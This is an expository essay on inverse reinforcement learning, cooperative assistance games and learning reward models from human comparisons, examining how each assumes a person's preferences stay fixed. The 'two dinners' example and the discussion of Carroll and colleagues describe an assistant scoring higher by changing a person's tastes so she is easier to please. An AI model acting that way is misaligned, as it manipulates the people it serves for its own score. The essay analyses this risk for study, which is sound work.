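$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right]=w\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

They call $\mu(\pi)$ the feature expectations of the policy. It is Ng and Russell's count of future visits, with features in place of states. If the weights $w_t$ changed from step to step, the first equality would fail and $\mu(\pi)$ would no longer be enough to calculate a policy's value.

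The learner can perform nearly as well as the expert without finding the true weights. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its total reward is within ε of the expert's for every $w$ that Abbeel and Ng allow (those whose entries' absolute values add up to at most 1). Their algorithm starts from a random policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats until the margin is small. They prove that it stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They warn that the final weights may not be the expert's.

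The first test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Each region had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by methods that copied the expert's actions directly. Those methods have to guess in squares where they have never seen the expert, but a learner that knows which regions are valuable can still act sensibly there.

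In the second test, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions above all, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as he could. Collisions occurred about 12% of the time in the nasty demonstration and about 13% of the time under the policy learned from it. For the nice style, both figures were close to zero. The learned weights also mostly made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one.

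Abbeel and Ng learned each driving style separately. Suppose an engineer instead gives their algorithm twenty trips by one driver, the first ten nasty and the last ten nice. The algorithm averages the features over all twenty trips, and in that average the driver has collisions about 6% of the time. The method allows a mixed policy, which picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and then keeps to it. A mixture that drives nastily on half its runs and nicely on the other half matches the average exactly. The guarantee still holds, because for any fixed $w$ this mixture scores as well as the twenty trips did. But the car still drives nastily on half its runs, even though the driver has switched to driving nicely.

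### Taxi routes and maximum entropy

Many mixtures of routes can produce the same average features, so matching the average doesn't settle how the learner should behave. In 2008 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by choosing the distribution that is as random as possible while still matching the demonstrations. On a road map, where each turn leads to a definite next road, the probability of a route τ becomes

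$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp\{w\cdot f(\tau)\}}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp\{w\cdot f(\tau')\}},\qquad f(\tau)=\sum_t\phi(s_t).$$

Here $f(\tau)$ is the route's feature totals, such as its minutes of driving and number of left turns. A driver who cares only about time, with a weight of −1 per minute, chooses a ten-minute route over an eleven-minute one 73% of the time. To fit $w$, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations.

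Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers' routes. Taxi data suit it well because a driver makes many trips between different places, and the same few features can describe all of them. The formula again uses one $w$ for every step, and the fitting procedure uses the same $w$ for every trip. Because the model allows for some randomness in people's choices, it can also treat a change in taste as randomness. If a driver takes the hill road for fifty days and then the valley road for fifty, the model rates the two roads equally and gives each a 50% chance for tomorrow, even though the dates suggest she will take the valley road.

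### What a constant reward makes possible

The main convenience of a fixed reward is that it makes inference possible at all, and even then only just. Rawat and Rust describe a general way to change a reward without changing behaviour. Take any function $h$ of the state and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s).$$

The person receives $h$, suitably discounted, when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves. Over a whole sequence of states, these gains and losses cancel except for the term at the start, which she cannot change. Every choice of $h$ therefore predicts the same behaviour.

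This matters because these rewards can lead to different predictions in new situations. Suppose a driver takes the main road 80% of the time and a back road 20%, because the back road leads to a slow level crossing. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always fit such behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. This gives −0.22 for the main road and −1.61 for the back road, and treats the delay at the crossing as a dislike of the back road itself. The fitted model would therefore still predict 80% and 20% if the council replaced the crossing with a bridge, or after any other change to where the roads lead.

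An observer could learn more by watching her before and after the council builds the bridge. If she starts using the back road, the crossing was the problem, and if she still avoids it, she dislikes the road for some other reason. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a reward function up to a constant. The proof holds only if the reward is the same in both environments. If the driver had come to enjoy country lanes during construction, the observer would wrongly attribute her new habit to the bridge.

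Now let the reward differ freely at every step. Whatever the person did at step $t$, set

$$R_t(s_t,a_t)=1,$$

and give everything else she could have done at that step a reward of 0. She has collected the highest possible reward at every step, so her behaviour was optimal. This works for a bee that always visits lavender and for one that chooses by the toss of a coin. It also says nothing about the next step, because no past observation limits $R_{t+1}$.

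An analyst can try to fit a person's behavior with a constant reward function that gives 1 to each action the person takes in a given situation and 0 to the others. She is then predicting that the person will do the same thing when the situation comes up again. If the person does something else, the analyst has to give up the reward function or treat the person as indifferent between the two actions. The case for fixed rewards is thus partly the same as the case in economics against explaining everything by changed tastes.

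### Rewards that change rarely or slowly

An observer can also narrow down the reward by assuming that it changes rarely or only in a few ways, rather than not at all. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (2025) notes that time-varying rewards worsen the ambiguity, which can then arise at every time step, and proposes two such assumptions to reduce it.

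One approach is to prefer explanations with as few switches between reward functions as possible. If a bee visits lavender twenty times and then clover ten times, a single switch after the twentieth visit explains the record and predicts clover for the thirty-first. If the bee alternates irregularly between the two, explaining the record may take a dozen switches, and the forecast is of little use.

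The other restriction is to build the rewards at all times from the same few features. This would help with the person whose rewards changed monthly, leaving 240 to estimate from a year of observation. If each month's rewards are a weighted mix of the same two features, the analyst needs 20 numbers for each feature (one for each action in each situation) and two weights for each month, or 64 numbers in all. The two features might be convenience and cost, with cost mattering more before payday. The analyst now has to assume that the features, rather than the rewards, stay fixed.

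A different approach is to keep updating the estimate. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) analyses an algorithm that adjusts its estimate by a constant step size, whereas many algorithms use steps that shrink over time. Shrinking steps can make an estimate slow to reflect a change. Suppose a quantity is 0 for the first hundred observations and 1 from then on. An average that weights every observation equally needs another hundred observations to reach one half, because each new one moves it less than the last. An estimate that always moves 5% of the way towards the latest observation, like the assistant's record of a person's values in Tomašev and colleagues' framework, needs fourteen.

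The drawback is that the second estimate never converges. However long the quantity stays constant, the estimate remains about as noisy as an average of the last 39 observations. A larger step makes the estimate follow changes faster but also makes it noisier. To measure how well their algorithm tracks changes, the researchers let the reward jump randomly between values, with probabilities that the algorithm is not given. The same tracking analysis appears in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

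Other methods allow several reward functions. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) distinguishes methods in which the reward differs between trajectories from those in which it can also change within one. Babes and colleagues (2011) developed an algorithm of the first kind. It groups the trajectories, fits a reward function to each group, regroups the trajectories using the fitted rewards, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Given the reformed driver's twenty trips, it would probably separate the nasty trips from the nice ones. An engineer would still have to check the dates to learn which group describes the driver now.

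The 2023 paper cites two methods that handle change within a trajectory, one by Nguyen and colleagues (2015) and one by Ashwood and colleagues (2022), who study animal behaviour. Both can learn from recorded data alone, but they require states to be discrete and rewards to be linear in known features. The newer framework is meant to remove these limits. Some other methods for evolving rewards need fresh interaction with the environment, which is a serious drawback when the data are, say, old hospital records.

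Animals are a good case for these methods because their needs change within hours. A thirsty mouse in a maze heads for water, and after drinking it may prefer to explore or return to its nest. A constant reward function would cover all of this if the state included thirst. But the observer sees only where the mouse goes, so she can either infer thirst as a hidden variable or let the reward for water fall over time. The choice hardly matters for predicting the mouse's next move. It matters more for predicting what the mouse would do on a day when it had already drunk its fill, because only the first model connects its behaviour to drinking.

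All these methods assume that the reward changes independently of the observer. This is reasonable when the observer only watches. The mouse's wants do not depend on the algorithm that later analyses the recording, so the methods can let the reward change over time and still safely treat it as exogenous. But when engineers use the inferred reward to build a system that deals with the same person every day, the system can affect what that person wants.

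### Changed behaviour with an unchanged reward

Some researchers went the other way and tried to explain reversals of choice without any change in the reward. Evans and his colleagues modelled people who plan inconsistently but have a fixed utility function. A standard form of such inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward $u$ that is $d$ hours away is

$$\frac{u}{1+kd}.$$

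Suppose a woman goes to bed at eleven, planning to get up at seven for a run. Staying in bed is worth 10 to her at seven, and having run is worth 15 at eight. With $k=1$, the night before, she values staying in bed at 10/9 ≈ 1.1 and the run at 15/10 = 1.5, so she sets the alarm. At seven, she values staying in bed at 10 and the run at only 15/2 = 7.5, so she turns the alarm off.

The utilities, 10 and 15, stayed the same throughout. An ordinary discount factor could not produce the reversal, because each extra hour of waiting would shrink a reward by the same proportion. An IRL method that assumes ordinary discounting would therefore have to treat one of her two choices as noise, while a method that accounts for the bias can use both to estimate the same utilities.

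The alternative explanation is that her preferences changed overnight, and her choices alone also fit it. The two explanations have different implications for what an assistant that controls the alarm should do. If she is biased, it should probably help her to get up. If she now wants something else, it is less clear why her wishes at eleven should overrule those at seven. The biased-planner models settle this by assuming she has only one utility function. They also depend on having the right model of the bias. Evans and his co-author warned that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to errors in IRL that are easy to overlook, and Paul Christiano had made a related criticism of goal inference in 2015.

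Behaviour also changes as people get better at something. A learner driver clips the kerb in her first week but not in her fifth, though she wanted to avoid it all along. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, try to recover the reward from the whole sequence of policies a learner goes through. They treat the direction in which she improves as evidence of what she wants.

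To see how this can work, let $x_t$ stand for the settings of her policy in week $t$, and suppose she changes them each week in the direction that raises her reward fastest. If her reward is $w\cdot\phi$, as in Abbeel and Ng's model, then

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=\alpha\,\nabla_x\big(w\cdot\mu(x_t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. An observer who knows how the settings affect the features can solve for $w$, up to its overall scale. A method that averaged her early and late driving would conclude that she does not much mind the kerb. This one would see that every change she made took her further from it.

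The weakness is that $w$ has to stay fixed while $x$ changes. People who practise something often come to want different things from it, as when a new runner starts out wanting to lose weight and ends up wanting to win races. If skill and goals both change, the observed changes in policy reflect both, and the observer needs another assumption to separate them. People also probably don't improve in steps as regular as the equation requires.

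### Route planning at Google Maps

None of these relaxations has displaced the fixed reward in large applications. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The paper traces its method back to Kalman's 1964 work and aims to learn which routes travellers prefer. Its model treats each road segment as a state and each permitted turn as an action, which gives about 200 million states. The training data were 110 million trips from a two-week period. The largest version has 360 million parameters, including one for every road segment, and its final training run took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

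The baseline was a conventional planner that looks for the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's own route exactly. The learned rewards raised accuracy by 15.9% for cars worldwide, from about 43% of trips to about 50%. They raised it by 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested in a smaller set of cities.

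A fixed reward has a practical advantage because Google can calculate the reward of every road segment once, store the results in a database and answer each request with a fast search for the best path. The researchers say that running a learned policy at every step of every requested route would be far too slow. If preferences changed from hour to hour, Google would have to recalculate and store the rewards each time.

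The model allows preferences to differ between regions, but everyone within a region shares one reward function. Each region's rewards did worse when the researchers tried them elsewhere, which suggests that local tastes matter. The researchers mention personal rewards as a direction for later work.

A constant reward is probably a good approximation over two weeks. But the test trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips, so the results cannot show how long the learned preferences stay accurate. One of the paper's examples suggests how they might go out of date. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model corrected the mistake by giving the gated segment a large positive reward, which represents a correction to the map as a preference for driving through the gate. If the owner ever shut the gate, the model would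 keep routing drivers through it until someone retrained it.

The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, many of whom were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. Their trips are therefore evidence partly of what they wanted and partly of what the earlier planner recommended, but the paper's model of choice has no term for the recommendation.

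## Assistance games, where the robot cannot change the human's goal

Unlike the observer in IRL, the robot in an assistance game acts alongside the person it learns from. The two are players in one game and have the same aim.

In the early and mid-2010s, some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, expected to rely on IRL. Their rough plan was to apply it to a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. They knew this was naive, and assistance games grew out of doubts about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described two flaws in using IRL this way. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's goal as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that she wants coffee, but it should not end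 up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot aim to get her what she wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes people do a task efficiently, as though nobody were learning from them, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to show it where she keeps the spare coffee, even though this slows her down.

### The rules of the game

The game they proposed, cooperative IRL or CIRL, consists of

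$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R),\{\Theta,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\},P_0(s_0,\theta),\gamma\rangle.$$

$S$, $T$ and $\gamma$ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $\Theta$ is a set of "static reward parameters", one of which, θ, describes what this human wants. The game starts with a joint draw of the first state and θ from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees θ. At every step, the two players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The robot's policy may depend on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

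The game holds the human's preferences fixed, since its transition function $T$ has no rule for changing θ. It draws θ from $P_0$ at the start, and neither chance nor either player can change it afterward, so the human's preferences are both stationary and exogenous.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, both gain when she teaches and it learns, so the designer does not have to reward teaching or learning separately. Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled a helper for someone with a hidden goal, but they treated her as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentives to teach and learn with a game in which the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where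 θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot and makes two staples, she earns 1.02. But the robot then estimates her θ at 0.25, the average of the values below a half, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns 1, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

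The robot gets no more evidence once the human's turn is over, so its best policy is to act on its average estimate of θ. This makes sense only if she still wants what she wanted while teaching. If she stopped wanting staples in the meantime, the robot would still make 90 of them.

### One planner and one hidden goal

General methods for planning with two players who know different things take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who sees what both players can see, but does not see θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if your θ is below 0.45", which she applies to her own θ.

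The coordinator is then a single agent solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP where part of the state is hidden. This POMDP has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The human's only private information is the θ she saw at the start, so the coordinator doesn't have to track everything each player has privately observed, as it would in most games of this kind. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

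The reduced problem is still large because the coordinator has to choose among all possible rules for the human at each step. With four actions and ten possible values of θ, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential complexity by using the fact that the human has full information.

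A constant θ helps the robot because all its evidence bears on one target. After each human action, it updates its belief by

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H_t\mid s_t,b_t;\theta).$$

Suppose there are two possible goals, and the human picks the action that suits her goal 80% of the time. If her goal is fixed, each action multiplies the odds of the goal it suits by four, so five actions in a row that suit the same goal turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If her goal had a 5% chance of switching before each step, the robot could never be more than 95% sure of her goal at the start of a step.

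The coordinator could handle that sort of change by keeping a belief about the current θ instead of the original one, so the reduction does not strictly need a constant θ. More importantly, a constant θ limits how the robot can raise its score. The robot can move the world to a state the human values more, or prompt her to do something that reveals more about her goal, but it cannot gain by changing that goal.

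### Teaching a robot to cross a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching in a simulation. For the first half of each run, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot observed. Then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward was a weighted sum of three or ten features of the map, with weights θ that the robot estimated by maximum entropy IRL.

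One version of the human behaved like an expert working alone. In the example the researchers show, she went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, and the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The other version chose the path τ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and η is the weight she puts on teaching. This human visited both of the high-reward areas, and the robot learned about both.

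Across 500 randomly drawn values of θ, the instructive human did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Her teaching worked best when the robot expected her to be good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching her, and if it expects perfection, it cannot tell apart the many values of θ that predict the same path.

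These results are good evidence that a cooperative person should not simply perform the task as well as she can. But both humans were algorithms, and the researchers scored the robot against the same θ that the human had taught, so the experiment does not show how well what she taught would hold up if her goal changed.

### Two dinners

An invented example shows what changes when the robot can alter θ. A robot cooks for a woman on two evenings. She prefers either curry or fish, and the robot thinks each is equally likely. Her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other dish 2. A ready meal is worth 6 whichever she prefers. She eats without comment, so the robot learns nothing from serving a dish. It can ask what she likes, but she dislikes questions, so asking subtracts 5.

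If θ is fixed, guessing earns an average of 6 an evening, or 12 over both evenings, the same total as serving two ready meals. A robot that asks on the first evening can serve her favourite both times, for a total of 10 − 5 + 10 = 15. Her answer adds 8 to the total and asking subtracts 5, so asking is the best plan.

Now suppose that a single ready meal gives her a lasting taste for them, so that from then on a ready meal is worth 10 to her and anything else 2. If we score each dinner by the taste she has when she sits down to it, two ready meals earn 6 + 10 = 16, which is more than the robot would earn by asking. The robot never finds out whether she preferred curry or fish, and doesn't need to, because it has replaced that taste with one it already knows how to satisfy. She has become easier to please, but no dinner is worth more to her than her old favourite was.

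Carroll and colleagues call this way of scoring real-time reward. They also consider scoring every step by the person's initial reward function, or by her final one. These rules give different answers:

| Taste that scores each dinner | Ask, then serve her favourite twice | Serve two ready meals |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste that evening (real-time) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Her taste at the start (initial) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
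| Her taste at the end (final) | 5 + 10 = 15 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

CIRL has only one θ, so there is no need to choose between these rules. If θ could change, the shared payoff would not protect the human. If both players maximised real-time reward, the ready meals would be the best joint plan for her too, because she would also score the second dinner by the taste she has by then. The general worry is that AI systems will make people easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues trace it partly to Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

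A robot that plans with the original CIRL model would not serve ready meals in order to change her taste, because its model does not include that effect. Training by trial and error on real people could still produce this behaviour, since it reinforces whatever scores well, even through effects that nobody modelled. If the planning robot ran out of fish one evening and served a ready meal, and this changed her taste so that she later asked for another, the robot would wrongly conclude that she had preferred them all along.

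### A human who is still learning her own rewards

CIRL also assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants. People often have to find out by trying things, as when someone rearranges her desk several times before she likes it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, designed a game for such cases. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round the human asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees only which arm she asked for and which one it pulled.

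The paper introduces the problem by noting that preferences change with experience and time. But in the formal game, θ now describes the payouts and is drawn at random once, at the start. It then stays fixed, and only the human's knowledge of it changes.

A robot that ignores the fact that she is still learning can make her early mistakes permanent. Suppose she knows a café where half the lunches are good, and she tries a new one where 70% are. Her first lunch there has a 30% chance of being bad. If it is bad, and she always goes to the café with the best average so far, she won't return. A robot that takes her wherever she asks to go most often won't take her back either. Chan and colleagues prove that such a human and robot can get stuck on the worse option permanently. A robot that accounts for her learning can take her to every café occasionally, and less often over time, until her requests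 settle on the best one.

In the simulations, several simple learning algorithms played the role of the human, with four arms and 50 rounds. One algorithm repeats an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. It does badly alone but is easy to help, because its next request shows the robot whether the last pull won. With a robot's help, its regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted algorithm. For a human who usually picks the arm with the best average so far, a robot that correctly modeled her learning raised the total reward by 2.13, but a robot that assumed she already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95.

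A robot is not told how a real person learns. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that modelling a person as a learner is usually enough to infer her preferences well, even with the wrong settings for her learning algorithm. Assuming the wrong algorithm altogether is probably a more serious error, and Chan and colleagues found that a robot that made it sometimes did harm.

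From the outside, finding out what one likes can look just like coming to like it. A woman who starts to ask for olives after a robot has served them three times may have discovered a taste she always had, or she may have acquired one. Chan and colleagues measure the pair's performance by its regret,

$$\bar{R}(t)=\sum_k(\mu^*-\mu_k)\,T_k(t),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average payout of arm $k$, $\mu^*$ is that of the best arm, and $T_k(t)$ counts the pulls of arm $k$ so far. The formula requires every μ to stay the same whatever the robot pulls. If it does, a robot that gets her to try olives is correcting her ignorance of her own tastes, and she would agree with its choice if she knew θ. If the olives change her taste, their μ depends on how often the robot has served them, and they may be the best arm only because the robot kept choosing them.

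Robotics researchers have also tried to model changes in the person. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) aims to learn how people's preferences, goals and understanding of physics change. This covers more than the bandit does, but it groups a corrected belief about how objects move with a new goal, and a robot that can influence both needs to treat them differently.

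### Goals that change from round to round

Researchers have since made assistance games much larger but still treat θ the same way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) allows about $10^{400}$ possible values of θ, but still draws one at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also draws θ with the first state and shows it only to the human.

θ does change in the game that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, analyse. In each round the human sees her current preference, $\theta^{(t)}$, and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The players can cope with changing preferences because they are learning a code, in which each of her actions stands for certain wants. A good code remains useful when she wants something else the next day.

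The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so they drift but the assistant cannot influence them. This restriction also matters for how the researchers measure success. They compare the players' total reward with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}).$$

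Both sums use the same $\theta^{(1)},\ldots,\theta^{(T)}$, so comparing them is fair only if the human would have wanted the same things in the same order whatever the players had done.

With α at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the researchers' algorithms reduce the average shortfall per round towards zero. In the basic version, halving the bound on this shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds. It takes about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on which sequences of human actions stand for which assistant policies. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve this for a larger α, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

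Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider preferences that respond to earlier play, but an adversary chooses each one to make the players fail. Suppose there are three things the human might want and only two signals she can send. The adversary can hold the players to an average success rate of one half, while the best fixed code, chosen with hindsight, would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. This gap of a sixth per round remains however long they play. The ready-meals example is a different problem, because there the robot's influence on the woman's preferences raises the score.

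## Learning a reward model from human comparisons, 2017 to 2018

In an assistance game, the human shows the robot what she wants by acting. This doesn't work for tasks she can't do herself. Nobody can control the joints of a one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip, for example, but almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for training agents on such judgments. The paper describes it as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state her preferences.

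In principle, a person could score everything an agent does, but the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, instead used people's judgments to train a reward model, which then scored the agents' behavior. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

### Turning choices into scores

The person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one she prefers. She can also call it a tie, or say she can't compare them, in which case the researchers leave the pair out.

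The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each observation $o$ and action $a$, and a clip's score is the sum of these numbers. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The predicted chance that she prefers clip $c^1$ to clip $c^2$ is

$$\hat P(c^1\succ c^2)=\frac{\exp\hat R(c^1)}{\exp\hat R(c^1)+\exp\hat R(c^2)},\qquad \hat R(c)=\sum_t\hat r(o_t,a_t).$$

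If the first clip scores 3 and the second scores 1, the chance that a person prefers the first is 88%. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other. The formula is also Rust's rule for Harold Zurcher's choices, limited to two options.

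Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the loss as small as possible:

$$-\sum\Big[y\log\hat P(c^1\succ c^2)+(1-y)\log\hat P(c^2\succ c^1)\Big].$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and $y$ is 1 if she chose the first clip, 0 if she chose the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.13 to the loss and choosing the second adds 2.13.

People sometimes press the wrong key. The formula implies that such mistakes almost vanish when one clip is far better than the other, but Christiano and colleagues assumed that the error rate stays constant. They modeled people as answering at random 10% of the time, which replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P+0.05$. Without this change, a single mistake on a pair whose scores differ by 8 would add about 8 to the loss, and fitting would shrink the gap between the scores even if it were real. With the change, the same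 mistake adds only about 3.

These formulas assume stationary preferences because they leave out time. The reward $\hat r(o,a)$ has no time subscript, and each record in the database contains two clips and an answer but no date. If a person gives opposite answers about the same pair a month apart, the model can represent this only as indecision or error. The approach is still standard for language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) opens its chapter on reward modelling with the Bradley-Terry model.

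### The training loop

Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total of $\hat r$. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The system adds the person's answers to the database and refits $\hat r$, and the agent continues training with the new version.

To choose useful pairs, the researchers trained several copies of the reward model on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

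Collecting comparisons throughout training was very important, because the early clips captured only part of what makes for good play. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, an agent learning the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged walker move to the right. With 700 comparisons from a person, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the task's real reward function. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

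The researchers then used 5,500 human comparisons on each of seven Atari games, and the results were more mixed. Agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. On the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and their agent beat the one trained on the game's own score.

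The contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They also trained agents to do things for which nobody had written a reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a member of the team supplied in under an hour.

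The comparison between human and simulated labellers is rough, because the human results come from a single run per task while the simulated results average three or five runs. The main finding, that a few hours of human judgments can replace a reward function, doesn't depend on that comparison.

A fixed reward function is a reasonable assumption over five hours, especially for this task, because the contractors did not have to consult their own tastes. They had written instructions, which stayed the same even if a contractor got bored. For the hopping robot, they were to look first at how far its centre moved to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. Lambert and colleagues later asked whether professional labellers follow such instructions or their own values, and whether labelling many examples in a row shifts what they prefer.

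### Success against a known reward

The simulated labeller, which the researchers call a synthetic oracle, is a short program that picks whichever clip earned more reward in the underlying task. The learning algorithm has no access to this reward. After training, the researchers measure how much of it the agent earns.

Christiano and colleagues define a reward function $r$ as generating a person's preferences if she prefers one clip to another whenever its total reward under $r$ is higher. If such an $r$ exists and the researchers know it, they can measure the agent's success numerically. Otherwise, as with the backflips, they can only watch videos and judge whether the agent does what they wanted.

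Measuring success this way is quick and objective, but the oracle answers from the same $r$ throughout, so the preferences being learned can't change. In the main experiments, the researchers also used the task's reward to score agents trained on human labels. They removed the original robot tasks' penalty on large turning forces because nobody can see those forces in a video.

In a follow-up, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games. Most of their experiments again used the oracle, partly because it let them run many more. It also helped them to work out why an agent had failed. They list four possible causes:

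1. The reward model does not fit the answers.
2. The agent does not maximise the learned reward.
3. The labeller makes mistakes.
4. The labeller wants something other than what the game rewards.

Only the first two can occur with the oracle. The fourth occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, where people marked the agent down for dying even though dying does not lower the game's score. The agent trained on their answers did badly, partly for that reason and partly because this game is very sensitive to labelling errors.

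There is no entry for a labeller whose preferences change. Her later answers would count as mistakes or as disagreement with the game's score, depending on which of her views matched it.

### The reward that Christiano and colleagues expected to change

Christiano and colleagues note that their reward estimate, $\hat r$, "may be non-stationary", and for that reason they choose policy gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. The estimate changes because new comparisons keep coming in, even if the person who gives them never changes her mind. They use the term a second time for the situations the agent gets into, which change as it learns to play.

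The difference matters because old answers stay useful if only the estimate changes, but go out of date if the person's preferences change. The more of these outdated answers there are, the longer the estimate takes to reflect the new preferences, and an agent that keeps up with $\hat r$ is still following an outdated model.

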